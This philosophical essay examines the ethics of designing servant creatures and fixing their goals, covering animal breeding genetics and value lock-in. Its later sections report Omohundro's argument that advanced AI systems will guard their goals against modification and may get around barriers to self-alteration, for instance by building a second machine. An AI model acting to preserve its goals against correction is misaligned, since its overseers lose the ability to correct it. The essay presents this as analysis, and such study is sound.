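Bales agrees that willing servants would lack self-respect, but he gives a broader argument, that creating them impairs their autonomy. By a willing servant he means an artificial being that people create to satisfy their desires or follow their orders, that wants to do so, and that has no contrary desire. To make the case as favourable to its creators as he can, he also assumes that the servant:

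- has a mind roughly as sophisticated as a human's;
- has no desires except those connected with serving;
- enjoys serving;
- never has to do anything immoral;
- could leave at any time, though it never will; and
- has wanted to serve from the moment it came into existence.

These assumptions remove many of the usual objections, since nobody beats the servant, lies to it or locks it in. Bales argues that its autonomy is still impaired, for two reasons.

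The first reason is that the creature's desires are derivative. It wants to vacuum because someone wants a clean room, and to cook because someone wants dinner. If that person decided to eat out, the creature would have no reason to cook. Bales thinks a being hardly governs itself if it has to find out what somebody else wants before it can want anything.

He compares the servant to the "deferential wife", Thomas Hill's 1973 example. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and has sex with him whenever he is in the mood. Her husband needn't force her, but her servility plausibly makes her less autonomous. Even she has many desires of her own, whereas the willing servant has none.

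Chomanski thinks that obsessiveness, rather than servility, impairs the wife's autonomy. Bales disagrees, and he seems to be right. A chess player can be so obsessed that he forgets to eat and loses his friends, without putting himself below anyone. The wife puts herself below her husband, and would do so even if she weren't obsessive about it.

Bales's second reason is that someone designed the servant to be useful, and serving is the core of why it exists. He thinks this origin impairs its autonomy whatever it wants, so the argument also covers a robot that loves folding laundry for its own sake. All human desires have outside causes too, but nobody designed humans to be used as tools.

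The claim that being designed makes a creature less free is harder to accept after comparing Ernie and Bert, who governed themselves equally well although a goddess had designed only Ernie. Petersen argues similarly that if natural selection produced humans who loved nothing more than making others happy, and those humans were free, an exact duplicate made by the Person-o-Matic would be free too.

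Bales would reply that autonomy depends on more than a person's psychology. He follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that autonomy is partly an ideal of how people should relate to one another. To explain how slavery impairs a man's autonomy, we have to mention the slaveholder as well as the man's psychology. Bales argues that someone who designs a person as a tool disrespects that person's agency in a way that a process like evolution can't.

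The slaveholder matters, though, because he can stop the slave from doing what the slave wants. Bales assumes that his servant could leave at any time. If its maker died the next day, nobody would have any power over it. Like Ernie, it could still resent being used, but that complaint is closer to Chomanski's objection about manipulativeness than to any defect in the servant's ability to govern itself. Derivative desires, by contrast, would be a defect in the servant even if nobody had intended them.

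### Labradors and the restaurant order

If it is wrong to create beings with servile desires, breeders may seem to wrong labradors by breeding them to enjoy retrieving. Bales replies that labradors have plenty of desires that don't depend on what any human wants. Even their desire to fetch often lasts long after the owner is tired of throwing. They also have much simpler minds than humans, so respecting their agency probably requires much less.

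Another possible counterexample is a couple who have a child in a very repressive society, where the child will have almost no autonomy. Few people would say the couple act wrongly. Bales answers that they don't intend their child to be servile, and that the child will still have far more autonomy than a willing servant. He also thinks people have a broad right to have children, because doing so gives meaning to many lives. A company would struggle to claim a similar right to breed farm workers.

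The last objection is the non-identity problem. The servant has a good life and would otherwise not have existed, so creating it does not make it worse off. Like Woodward, Bales replies that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. In his example, a husband wrongs his wife by changing her lunch order to something healthier while she is in the restroom.

But the woman's husband overrode a choice she had already made, whereas the willing servant hadn't chosen anything before its creators designed it. Kavka's case of the slave child, which Bales also uses, is a better comparison. It is still inexact, because the child would presumably have hated being a slave.

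Bales claims only that we have a strong reason not to create willing servants, which other reasons might outweigh. He worries that he may be wrongly treating artificial minds as if they were human. He also suspects that if scientists were about to genetically engineer a new intelligent species, we would see something "morally impoverished" in using that power to make mere servants, but Fletcher's proposal suggests that not everyone would.

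### Two designs for a farm worker

The farm-work creature isn't a willing servant in Bales's sense. It wants to hoe, not to please the company, and would be just as happy hoeing an abandoned field. It also has other desires, and might come to prefer spending time with a friend to hoeing. Its desires are therefore not derivative, and Bales says making sure a being serves us to some extent needn't impair its autonomy. His argument about origins still applies, because the company gave the creature its love of hoeing for the company's benefit.

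Now suppose the company has a second design, based on Bailey's dopamine animal. This worker is just as clever and happy, but the only thing it loves is doing what the foreman says. In an ordinary week the two workers would be hard to tell apart, because the foreman always tells them to hoe. But if the company buys a weeding machine, the first worker asks for a garden, while the second stands in the yard waiting for orders. If the foreman tells them to clear a blocked thresher without switching it off, the first refuses because it wants to be able to hoe tomorrow, but the second obeys.

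The second design seems much worse than the first, even if the foreman never gives a dangerous order. Petersen's main argument can't easily explain why, because both workers came into existence with their desires, enjoy satisfying them, and are free to leave. Schwitzgebel and Bales's explanation is that the second worker has no view of what is good for itself that could ever count against the foreman's. Petersen is more convincing about the first worker. If it has friends, decent pay and a real chance to do something else, it is hard to say what it lacks just because it loves something unusual.

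But a love of hoeing doesn't guarantee self-respect. Suppose the company promises its workers a day of rest after the harvest and then cancels it. A worker with self-respect would feel wronged and say so, even if it was glad to be back in the fields. A worker that thought the broken promise didn't matter, because it was made only to a worker, would have the same fault as Klara.

A company that could choose its workers' desires would be tempted to breed this reaction out, because complaints cost money. Each generation might be slightly more obedient than the last, and the company could truthfully report that its workers had never been happier. Petersen warns that people who could make such servants would have a strong incentive to find arguments for doing it, and that we should correct for this with a wide margin for error. He says he sometimes feels that something is wrong with his own conclusion.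 If reasonable people still disagree after careful thought, he would rather not make the servants, because he considers the risk of creating a new race of slaves far worse than the risk that some happy lives never begin.

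## Can a creature's goals be fixed for good?

A company that had bred complaints out of its workers would want them to stay that way. But a desire can be permanent in three different ways:

- It can last for one creature's whole life.
- It can reappear in every generation of its descendants.
- It can withstand the creature's own efforts to get rid of it.

Goal lock-in requires that a goal last for a creature's whole life, pass to its descendants, and persist even if the creature wants to be rid of it. A goal can have some of these properties without the others. Each new litter of puppies loves chasing toys, but the fondness fades as the dogs get older. A woman's love for her son may be lifelong and impossible for her to give up, but nobody inherits it from her. If a species were created to love hoeing, lock-in would require that a worker still enjoy it at sixty, that its grandchildren love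 it too, and that the love persist even if one of them decided it would rather not have it.

### What genes can set

Genes contain no description of a hoe, so they can't directly specify a love of hoeing. They can influence how a brain develops, including which sensations feel good, how strong a drive is, and what an animal learns easily. Yudkowsky (2006) gives the example of a hug from someone we love. The pleasure depends on where the nerve fibres lead, and natural selection could have connected them to areas involved in pain instead. Anyone who designs a new mind has to make similar choices, such as which sensations will feel good.

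The company could breed apes that enjoy repetitive movement, warm sun and straight lines. A young worker given a hoe would then probably learn to love hoeing. But the same rewards might lead it to love raking or drumming instead if it came across those first. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about parents, who can choose how to raise a child although natural selection has already determined what each upbringing can produce. A girl can become a happy adult through many different upbringings, though none will turn her into a fish.

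Genes can also make a desire depend on circumstances, though this takes a more complex mechanism. Yudkowsky points out that an animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs a way to sense the cold, while one that always has thick fur does not. Similarly, a worker that always wants to hoe would be simpler to make than one that wants to hoe only when there are weeds, but it would be miserable every winter because there would be no weeds to hoe.

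### The Siberian foxes

The best-known attempt to breed a new attitude into an animal began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. Experimenters put a hand into each fox's cage and bred only those that reacted with the least fear, fewer than one in five in each generation. By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. According to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a first-hand account by one of the experimenters, these "elite" foxes made up 2% of that generation, and their share later rose to about 70%.

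The title of that article repeats the common mistake that the experiment's founding foxes were wild. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) showed in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that they descended from farmed foxes. Farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. A promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928, and a 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms. DNA inherited through the mother, from 24 of the experiment's foxes, traced entirely to Canada.

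Belyaev was therefore strengthening a friendliness that some of his foxes already had, which helps explain why the breeding took only about ten generations. When he tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up. The company might succeed just as quickly if some chimpanzees already enjoyed digging in rows, but the fox experiment is no reason to expect success if none did.

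Belyaev also reported that selecting foxes for tameness alone had produced floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. If he was right, breeding a creature for one desire might also change it in ways nobody had planned. White patches appeared in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones. However, Canadian farm foxes already had white patches and sometimes floppy ears, and Lord and colleagues argue that chance alone could produce large differences between such small populations. They also found no data showing that the tamer foxes in the selected group were the ones with patches. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) replies that Lord and colleagues' criteria are too strict and that a small core of traits does go with domestication, but it agrees there is little evidence that the same genes cause all of them.

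The experiment shows that selection can change what an animal wants and that its young can inherit the change, but not that the change would last without the breeders. They have kept the tame foxes as a closed line, with about 300 breeding animals according to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion from 2025, reports that crossing selected foxes with unselected ones produced young of intermediate fearfulness. Even within the closed line, about three foxes in ten are still not elite after decades of selection.

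### The breeder's equation

Breeders can predict how fast a trait will change with a simple equation:

Response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the average of their whole generation. Heritability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the proportion of the differences between individuals that comes from differences in their genes. The response is how much the average changes in the next generation.

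Suppose the company's apes choose to hoe for an average of 20 hours a week, and the company breeds only from a group that averages 30. The selection differential is 10 hours. If the heritability is 0.5, the response is 0.5 × 10 = 5 hours, so the next generation will average 25 hours. If the company could repeat that gain for four generations, the average would reach 40. Foxes breed every year, but a chimpanzee takes more than a decade to grow up, so four generations would take about half a century.

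The same equation applies if selection starts to favor apes that care less about hoeing. Suppose the company stops choosing the parents, and these apes raise more young because they spend more time caring for them. If the parents now average 4 hours less than their generation as a whole, the next generation's average will fall by 0.5 × 4 = 2 hours. High heritability therefore makes a desire easy to breed out of a population as well as into it.

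If the company selected for so long that every ape had the same relevant genes, the desire's heritability would fall to zero, because any remaining differences would come from experience. Selection could then no longer weaken the desire, at least until new mutations appeared, so in this respect a desire is most secure in a population when its heritability there is zero. Having two eyes is such a trait, since it depends heavily on genes but hardly varies.

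### What a dog's breed predicts

Dogs provide a larger test of how reliably breeding fixes behaviour. *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs and analysed the DNA of 2,155. Retrieving was the most heritable single behaviour in the survey, at about 53%, and answers to a group of questions about friendliness to people were about 67% heritable. The retrieving result gives some support to Petersen's assumption that a love of fetching can be inborn.

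But a dog's breed explained only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs. Both findings can be true because dogs of the same breed still differ in many of the genes that affect behaviour. Only 40% of golden retrievers scored in the top quarter for friendliness to people, compared with 22% of mixed-breed dogs. Of 57 greyhounds, 53 never buried their toys, but three often did.

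Owners' answers may also reflect what they expect of a breed. To reduce this bias, Morrill and colleagues studied mixed-breed dogs whose ancestry was hard to guess from their appearance. Border collie ancestry made these dogs slightly more responsive to commands, but Labrador ancestry had no significant effect on friendliness.

Elinor Karlsson, the study's senior author, says in the Broad Institute's *Dog genetics suggest that behavior is more than just breed* that personality is hard to breed for because it depends on many genes and on experience. But modern breeders have selected mainly for looks, whereas the company would select for behaviour. Jessica Hekman, the second author, warns in *Breed, Behavior, and Mutt Genomics* that the study grouped Labradors from working, show and pet lines together, and that its results don't mean careful selection for behaviour is useless. I think the study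 is better evidence of what might happen once the company relaxed its standards than of what it could achieve by breeding. Its workers could still look alike while their desires varied more and more.

The survey also suggests that inherited inclinations may not last for life. Old dogs were nearly as calm as Great Pyrenees, the calmest breed, and puppies were far keener on toys than the average German shepherd, one of the keenest breeds. This evidence is indirect, because the survey compared dogs of different ages and didn't follow the same dogs over time. Still, testing workers' love of hoeing at fifteen might tell a company little about how they would feel at fifty.

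### Six genes at ten per cent

Friendliness in foxes probably depends on many genes that each make a small difference, so a fox with half of them can be half as friendly. Other traits work only when all their parts are present. Yudkowsky imagines a trait that needs six genes, each carried independently by 10% of a population. The chance that an individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

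Natural selection has to build a complex trait one step at a time, because it can hardly favour a trait that works in only one individual in a million. If gene B is useful only to an animal that already has gene A, B can't spread much until A is common. Yudkowsky concludes that any complex machinery in the human mind must be nearly universal among humans. This is why people everywhere feel joy, fear and disgust.

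By the same calculation, a complex trait is stable only when its parts are nearly universal. If each of the six genes occurs in 90% of a population, about 53% of individuals have all six. If each occurs in 99%, about 94% do.

A creator could insert all six genes at once rather than wait for evolution. But suppose a worker with two copies of each gene mates with an outsider who has none, and their children mate with the children of a similar couple. If the genes are inherited independently, only about 18% of the grandchildren will have all six, even if one copy of each is enough. The creator could raise this to 75% by placing the genes so close on a chromosome that they are almost always inherited together.

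Breeders usually avoid the difficulty by adjusting instincts that an animal already has. Herding, for example, comes from the sequence of behaviours wolves use to hunt. The company would likewise do better to strengthen rewards that apes already feel than to design a new desire. The disadvantage is that an existing reward is still tied to its original use. An ape that enjoys digging because its ancestors dug for food may lose interest in the field if it never finds anything to eat there.

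### Other ways to keep a goal in place

Creators could also use means that don't depend on genes for the desire itself.

| Means | In one worker | In its descendants | Against its own efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | Can be strong if it starts early | Someone must repeat it every generation | Varies, as with human habits |
| Control of reproduction | No effect | Strong while the company keeps control | No effect |
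| Engineered dependence | Controls what the worker does, not what it wants | Lasts if the dependence is heritable | Ends if the worker finds another supply |
| Limits on reconsidering | Strong | Lasts if the limits are heritable | Strong, but makes the worker less capable |

Upbringing and genes can work together. Belyaev's selected foxes differ from other foxes in the timing of the early period in which pups learn to form social bonds. The company could similarly breed workers with a long, impressionable childhood and have them spend it hoeing. But a worker who grew up in a town might learn to love something else, so the company would also have to control every worker's childhood.

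The company could control reproduction by deciding which workers have young or by making them all sterile. Since it has to make each chimera in the laboratory anyway, it could also use the original design every time. This would keep the workers uniform, but the company couldn't make any more if the laboratory closed.

Suppose instead that the workers need a vitamin that only the company sells. They will stay on the farm, but some of them may come to hate it. Their dependence makes them obey without locking in their goals. A legal obligation would do the same, because it ties a being to a task for a time but leaves it free to want something else. *Transhuman Parenthood* (Sethe, 2006) discusses such an obligation for a being made for a purpose, such as a dolphin uplifted to work underwater. The being would do the work as long as this caused no great discomfort or damage to its development,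 and would become a full citizen once it was mature and had committed to paying its debts.

Limiting how a worker can reconsider its goals comes closest to fixing them for good. The company could decide the result of the worker's reflection in advance, or make the worker feel sick at the thought of another life. But people use much the same abilities to question their desires as to solve practical problems. A worker that can work out why its way of hoeing damages the roots can probably also notice that hoeing is damaging its back. Making it less able to notice such problems would also make it a worse farmer.

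### The creature's own motive to stay the same

A creature may not want its goals to change, even if nobody stops it from changing them. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost all sufficiently advanced artificial systems will protect their goals from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture based on that paper, he imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who could give it the goal of burning them. The agent has a strong reason to refuse, because it judges the change by its current goals, and its future self would destroy the books it now loves.

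Suppose a worker wants only to hoe as much as possible, and expects to hoe for 40 hours a week for another 30 years, or 62,400 hours in total. A doctor offers a safe treatment that will replace its love of hoeing with an equally strong love of carpentry. The worker would refuse, even if carpenters had easier lives, because it would lose those 62,400 hours of hoeing and carpentry has no value under its present goal.

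Whether the worker would refuse depends on what it wants. If it wants to be content, and would be equally content as a carpenter, it has no reason to refuse. Omohundro makes a similar distinction for a chess-playing robot. If the robot's goal is to raise the number in a register that counts wins, it can change the number without playing. Likewise, a worker that wanted only the pleasure of hoeing might prefer a drug that gave it the same pleasure without the work.

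Omohundro also allows some exceptions. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent gives itself a new desire in order to deter others. Suppose a foreman often cheats a worker of its time in the fields. If the worker acquired a real desire for revenge and told him, he might stop. The new desire would then serve the worker's original goal, even though acting on it would take some time away from hoeing.

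A mind like a human's is also less unified than Omohundro's examples. The farm-work creature wants friends as well as hoeing. If it finds that it can't stop hoeing in time to see them, its present desires give it a reason to weaken its love of hoeing. Omohundro argues that conflicting goals waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever. He therefore expects self-improving systems to remove such conflicts. But the farm-work creature might remove its conflict by giving up hoeing rather than its friends.

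So a creature has a motive to keep whatever goals it has when it becomes able to change them, including any its creators gave it by accident. If the company meant to breed workers who love weeding but got workers who love pulling up all plants, a clever worker would have the same reason to keep that goal.

### What could undo the design

Mutation is probably the slowest of the forces that could change a species' goals. Suppose a trait needs six genes, and a mutation disables any one of them once in every 100,000 times a parent passes it on. If nobody selects against the broken copies, a line of descent will still have all six genes intact about 94% of the time after 1,000 generations, or roughly 20,000 years for apes. Chance can remove a useful gene much faster in a small population, where the few animals that carry it may happen to leave no young. A company that founded its line with a dozen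 apes would have to watch for such losses in every generation.

Culture can change behaviour within a single lifetime. Unlike foxes, the farm workers can talk, so one generation might decide that hoeing for the company is humiliating and teach its children to garden for themselves or to ignore the urge. Culture doesn't seem to erase basic drives, since Yudkowsky's examples of traits found in every known culture include a preference for sweet food, meal times, dancing and making promises. But people who like sugar can still fast or diet, and the workers might similarly stop hoeing while their inherited pleasure in rhythm and straight lines survived for thousands of years afterwards.

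Reflection could change a worker's desires even without a community. A worker might notice that the company profits from its enthusiasm, or ask why it should feel restless on its day off. This needn't weaken its love of hoeing, since people who learn why they like sugar still like it. But reflection could lead the worker to avoid the fields, take up another activity, or seek treatment. Creators who wanted to rule this out would need to make the love of hoeing stronger than all the worker's other desires combined, or keep the worker from developing many others.

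Of the things that could change a creature's goals, its access to the tools that made it is the hardest to control. Omohundro thinks an intelligent machine will treat any barrier to improving itself as another problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against altering its own program, it might build a second machine to do what it could not. He is discussing machines that want to improve themselves, which would normally want to keep their goals. But if a creature wanted different goals, barriers and revulsion might be no better at stopping it from changing them.

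An animal can't rewrite its brain as easily as a program can rewrite its code, but a worker that disliked its urges might find a drug that dulled them, or ask for help from a doctor who didn't feel sick at the idea. A worker could also change its descendants without changing itself, by selecting or editing embryos. According to Yudkowsky, someone who programs an artificial mind takes the roles of both parent and evolution, because the programmer decides its nature as well as its upbringing. Workers who learned to alter embryos would gain some of the same power over their own children. The company could try to keep the methods secret, but a species with human-like minds might eventually discover them for itself, as humans did.

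## Should creators with limited wisdom fix a creature's goals?

Suppose the company overcomes these obstacles and can make its workers' desires permanent. It could still have chosen the wrong desires, through any of three kinds of error:

- It could be wrong about what its design will produce. It breeds apes that dislike leaving a row unfinished, and gets workers who won't come in from a thunderstorm.
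- It could be wrong about what is good for the creature. The workers are content to hoe alone, as planned, and the company never learns how much more they would have enjoyed working in pairs.
- It could be wrong about morality. It gives its workers a deep loyalty to their owner, because everyone on its board thinks it acceptable to own such creatures.

Design errors are the easiest to catch, since a trial with twenty workers and one storm might reveal them. Errors about what is good for the creature take longer to catch, because some workers would have to grow old and try things the company never planned for them. A moral error might survive any number of trials, because the people judging the results share it. For example, a board that sees nothing wrong with owning workers could record a trial as a success because a worker went quietly to a new owner.

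### How likely is a moral error?

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines this as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. American slavery was one example, and he thinks the blame extended to people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

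Williams's first argument is from history. Nearly every past society did things we now find appalling, and many of the people responsible seem to have believed they were acting well. The Romans congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice, while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams thinks that we, like them, can see the moral progress we have made but not how much is left to make. He admits that he is not a historian and relies largely on his own impression.

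His other argument is about probability. Suppose we are 95% confident in each of 15 independent moral claims, such as that our prisons are not a catastrophe, or that our treatment of the world's poor is not. The chance that we are right about all 15 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A company that designs a mind also has to be right about many things, including how much its workers should fear death, trust strangers and resent an insult. It could be confident about each choice and still probably have made a mistake.

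Williams assumes there are moral facts that a whole society can get wrong. Someone who thinks morality is only what a society believes can reject both arguments, but could still be wrong about what a design will produce or whether the creature will flourish.

Because we don't know which of our practices is the catastrophe, Williams recommends making mistakes easier to discover and correct. He gives the Corwin Amendment as an example of what to avoid. The US Congress passed it in 1861 in the hope of preventing a civil war. If the states had ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery, even by a later amendment. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them renew them. A creator could similarly design a worker whose love of hoeing fades at thirty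 unless the worker has kept choosing to work in the fields.

### Yudkowsky on the designer's power

In December 2005 Yudkowsky gave a lecture on the responsibilities of people who design artificial minds, which *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* published the following year. Its main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human parents choose a child's upbringing but not the human nature she is born with.
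2. A designer chooses both.
3. People are responsible for what they have the power to choose.
4. So a designer is responsible for more than a parent is.

Yudkowsky doesn't state the third step, but the argument depends on it and few people would reject it. The parents of an anxious girl can say that they did their best with the temperament she was born with, but the company can't say this about an anxious worker whose temperament it chose.

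Yudkowsky thinks this power makes new crimes possible. Someone who rewired a child's brain so that a loving hug felt painful would deserve jail. A programmer who gave an artificial mind the same wiring would not be damaging an existing mind, but would be committing what Yudkowsky considers a different crime, designing and then creating "a broken soul". He also warns against assuming that an artificial mind would want freedom or be happier if people treated it well, because it would have these reactions only if its designers built them in. He concludes that its quality of life depends more on its design than on its treatment. This is less true of the farm-work creature, which has an ape's body and would suffer in a small cage whatever the company intended.

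Yudkowsky (2006) also argues against copying human nature, which a designer who doubted his own wisdom might think the safest choice. He thinks it is unethical to make something exactly like a human if there are better options, because evolution has left a good deal of darkness in our genes. He says we have an obligation to do better by our children "than we were done by". For example, he would not want to copy our tendency to return to much the same level of happiness whatever happens to us. He says neither winning the lottery nor losing a limb has been shown to change people's happiness for long. The psychology he relied on may have overstated how fully people adapt, but there are other human traits, such as cruelty, that a designer should leave out.

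But the case for copying human nature is stronger than Yudkowsky allows. Billions of people have lived with human nature, so we know its faults fairly well. A designer who departs from it exchanges these for faults that nobody has seen yet. If the company removed anger from its workers, for example, they might no longer notice when someone cheated them. Yudkowsky shows that a designer can't excuse a bad trait by saying that humans have it too, but he doesn't show that the designer knows how to do better. That is a reason to make any departure from human nature reversible.

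Yudkowsky himself hoped to build a powerful artificial intelligence that was not a person at all. He gave programmers three warning signs that they might be making one by mistake:

- It starts to talk about the mystery of conscious experience and its sense of being a self.
- It wants the public to recognise it as a person, and resents exclusion for its own sake.
- It learns through pleasure and pain and has a complex model of itself.

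These signs mean that a creature's makers should stop unless they are willing to accept the full responsibility of creating an intelligent species whose members have lives worth living, though he did not claim that the signs prove that something is a person. The absence of the signs is a less useful guide, because a company could breed workers that never resented exclusion but might still be persons.

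### When is it better to leave goals open?

A simple calculation shows how the creators' fallibility affects whether they should fix a creature's goals. Suppose the creature's life is worth 100 if it has the right goals and 20 if it has the wrong ones. The creators have a 60% chance of choosing the right goals (p = 0.6). If they leave the creature free to change its goals, it has a 50% chance of correcting wrong goals (r = 0.5) and a 10% chance of drifting from right goals to wrong ones (d = 0.1).

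Suppose 100 teams of creators each make one creature. Sixty teams choose the right goals and forty choose the wrong ones, and a life is worth 100 with the right goals and 20 with the wrong ones. If every team makes its creature's goals permanent, the average life is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If every team leaves the goals open to change, six of the sixty creatures with the right goals end up with the wrong ones, but twenty of the other forty end up with the right ones. That leaves 74 creatures with the right goals and 26 with the wrong ones, and the average rises to 0.74 × 100 + 0.26 × 20 = 79.2.

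Openness does better when it corrects more errors than it introduces, which means (1 − p)r > pd. With these values of r and d, this holds when p is below r/(r + d), or about 0.83. The scores of 100 and 20 affect how much better one policy is, but not which policy is better.

| Case | p | r | d | Locked | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68 | 79.2 |
| Wiser creators | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 96 | 90.4 |
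| Creature that rarely notices its errors | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 68 | 66.4 |
| Creature that is easily led astray | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 68 | 64.8 |

The difference grows if the same chances apply to each new generation. A locked species stays at 68%. In an open one, the share with the right goals rises from 60% to 74%, then to about 80%, and eventually settles near 83%, whatever the starting share. An open species can therefore outgrow its creators' mistakes if its members are more likely to correct an error than to make a new one.

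A company could easily misuse this calculation. It can't measure r and d without already knowing which goals are right, and it would be tempted to count every worker that left the fields as a case of drift. It also has some control over both numbers. If it breeds workers that are bad at reflecting, r will be low, and it can cite their poor judgement as a reason to fix their goals, even though it could have made them better at reflecting.

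The calculation omits harm to others. Suppose that leaving a creature's goals open adds a 1.1% chance that it will adopt goals so dangerous that the outcome is worth −1,000 instead of 20. That lowers the expected value by 0.011 × 1,020, or about 11.2 points, which cancels the whole advantage of openness in the original example.

The comparison also leaves out the creature's own claim to choose its goals. A mother may be much better than her adult daughter at picking careers that would suit the daughter, but hardly anyone would think this entitles her to have the daughter hypnotised into wanting the right one. If a designed creature has a similar claim, as Habermas's and Feinberg's arguments suggest in different ways, it could be wrong to lock in its goals even where doing so scores higher.

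### Goals that a mind can correct

Even if nobody has locked in a creature's goals, it may not use its freedom to change them. Omohundro's argument implies that a worker that simply wants to hoe will refuse treatment that would make it want something else. Telling it that its creators made a mistake wouldn't help, because it wants to hoe, not to have the goals its creators should have chosen.

An early proposal for avoiding this problem, in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, is that an artificial mind should treat the goals its makers give it as correctable. A second worker, for example, might want to spend its life well and have learned from the company that hoeing is a good way to do so. It may hoe as eagerly as the first. But if it finds that its hands are failing and that it is happiest when teaching the young, it has a reason to reconsider, because it has learned something about what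 it wanted all along.

The second worker still needs some standard for recognising a mistake. If it asks the company what a good life is, it can correct design mistakes but will inherit the board's moral errors. If it relies on its own judgement, the company gave it that judgement too. A correctable goal therefore doesn't remove the creators' influence, but it does stop one early guess about hoeing from determining everything else. It also gives the worker several sources of evidence, including its own experience and what it hears from people who don't work for the company.

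### The Sun Probe

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that creators owe a reflective mind the chance to change its values. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft as intelligent as a human, whose makers build it in orbit to plunge into the Sun. Its first thought is to set off. On the way, it revises its scientific theories and adjusts its instruments, and three days later it dies in ecstasy as it sends back its last findings. It knows that its makers gave it these desires and is delighted that they did.

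Sun Probe is a harder case than a servant who would die to please its owner. It doesn't put itself below anyone, and a human scientist might also think such discoveries worth dying for. Schwitzgebel and Garza feel there is "something beautiful and fitting" in it. They think the problem is how Sun Probe came to have its desires, and they compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, and gradually decides to become a solar scientist. By the time Second Probe makes its own plunge, it may differ from Sun Probe only in its memories. But it has considered other ways to live, so they think its choice is more fully its own.

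They derive the Value-Openness Design Policy from this. If an artificial being can reflect on its values as a human can, it should get an "appropriate, temporally extended opportunity to explore, discover, and possibly alter" them. They also base the policy on the creators' limited wisdom. Future minds may understand ethics better than we do, and giving a being the ability to surpass us but no chance to use it would be "a teasing half-gift".

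The main problem with Sun Probe is probably that it has no time to discover a mistake, rather than that someone designed its first desire. This would resolve the apparent conflict between the comparison of the two probes and the case of Ernie and Bert, who governed themselves equally well although a goddess had designed only one of them. Ernie had thirty years in which he could have changed his mind, while Sun Probe has three days. If its makers instead put Sun Probe in orbit for thirty years, with other probes to talk to and a real chance to take up different work, and it then chose the plunge, it would be hard to say what Second Probe had that it lacked.

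Time isn't enough, however, if a creature has no inclination to use it. Schwitzgebel later suggested a stronger requirement, that a designed person should tend to reconsider its makers' values and not just be able to. A farm that bred its workers never to wonder what was beyond the fence would satisfy neither version, even if it let them leave on any Sunday.

Schwitzgebel and Garza accept the policy's drawbacks. A mind whose final values nobody can predict would be less useful and more dangerous than one with fixed values. They say it might therefore be wise never to create a mind that deserves this much freedom. Creators could also avoid the policy by making something less reflective, but they would have to remove its capacity for pleasure, pain and conscious thought as well, or they could end up with a being whose moral status nobody could determine.

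### MacAskill on lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill worries about fixing the values of a whole civilisation, which he calls value lock-in when it is permanent. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on his book *What We Owe the Future*, quotes his comparison of society to molten glass that people can shape while it is hot. Once the glass cools, it may be beautiful or deformed, but it will be very hard to change.

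MacAskill expects that artificial intelligence could make value lock-in possible. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his argument that software can be copied almost perfectly, so an artificial agent could outlast any machine it runs on and keep its values indefinitely. Apes can't be copied this way, and mutation, culture and reflection would all work against a permanent love of hoeing. But a bad goal would still be terrible if it lasted only a thousand years.

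The analogy with glass also suggests a reason to wait that the calculation left out. A company that fixes its workers' goals now gives up the option of deciding in the next decade, when it will know more. Waiting is risky if the creatures might adopt dangerous goals in the meantime, but a creator that is unsure and can tolerate that risk should usually wait.

MacAskill would prefer to avoid locking in any values. If lock-in is going to happen, he wants the values to be open-minded and morally exploratory. He also thinks that publicly ruling out lock-in would stop people from racing to lock in their own values first. Two companies breeding rival species could get into a similar race, each cutting its trials short for fear that the other's creatures would fill the farms.

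Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that MacAskill presumes to be a partial legislator for humanity without anyone's consent. He adds that favouring open-minded values is different from accepting deep disagreement, which requires tolerating closed-minded people too. The same objection applies to a creator who breeds workers that can never stop questioning their lives. Some workers might try carpentry and drumming, return to the fields, and not want to think about it again. Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy can allow for this because it gives a creature an opportunity to explore, and most people given that opportunity eventually settle down.

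### What might still need fixing

Defenders of goal lock-in can reply that no starting point is neutral. A creature with no desires would never do anything, so its creators have to give it some, and those first desires will affect everything it later chooses. Openness is also a value that somebody has to install. A video by A Happier World, based on MacAskill's book, describes a similar paradox in which preventing lock-in means locking in some values.

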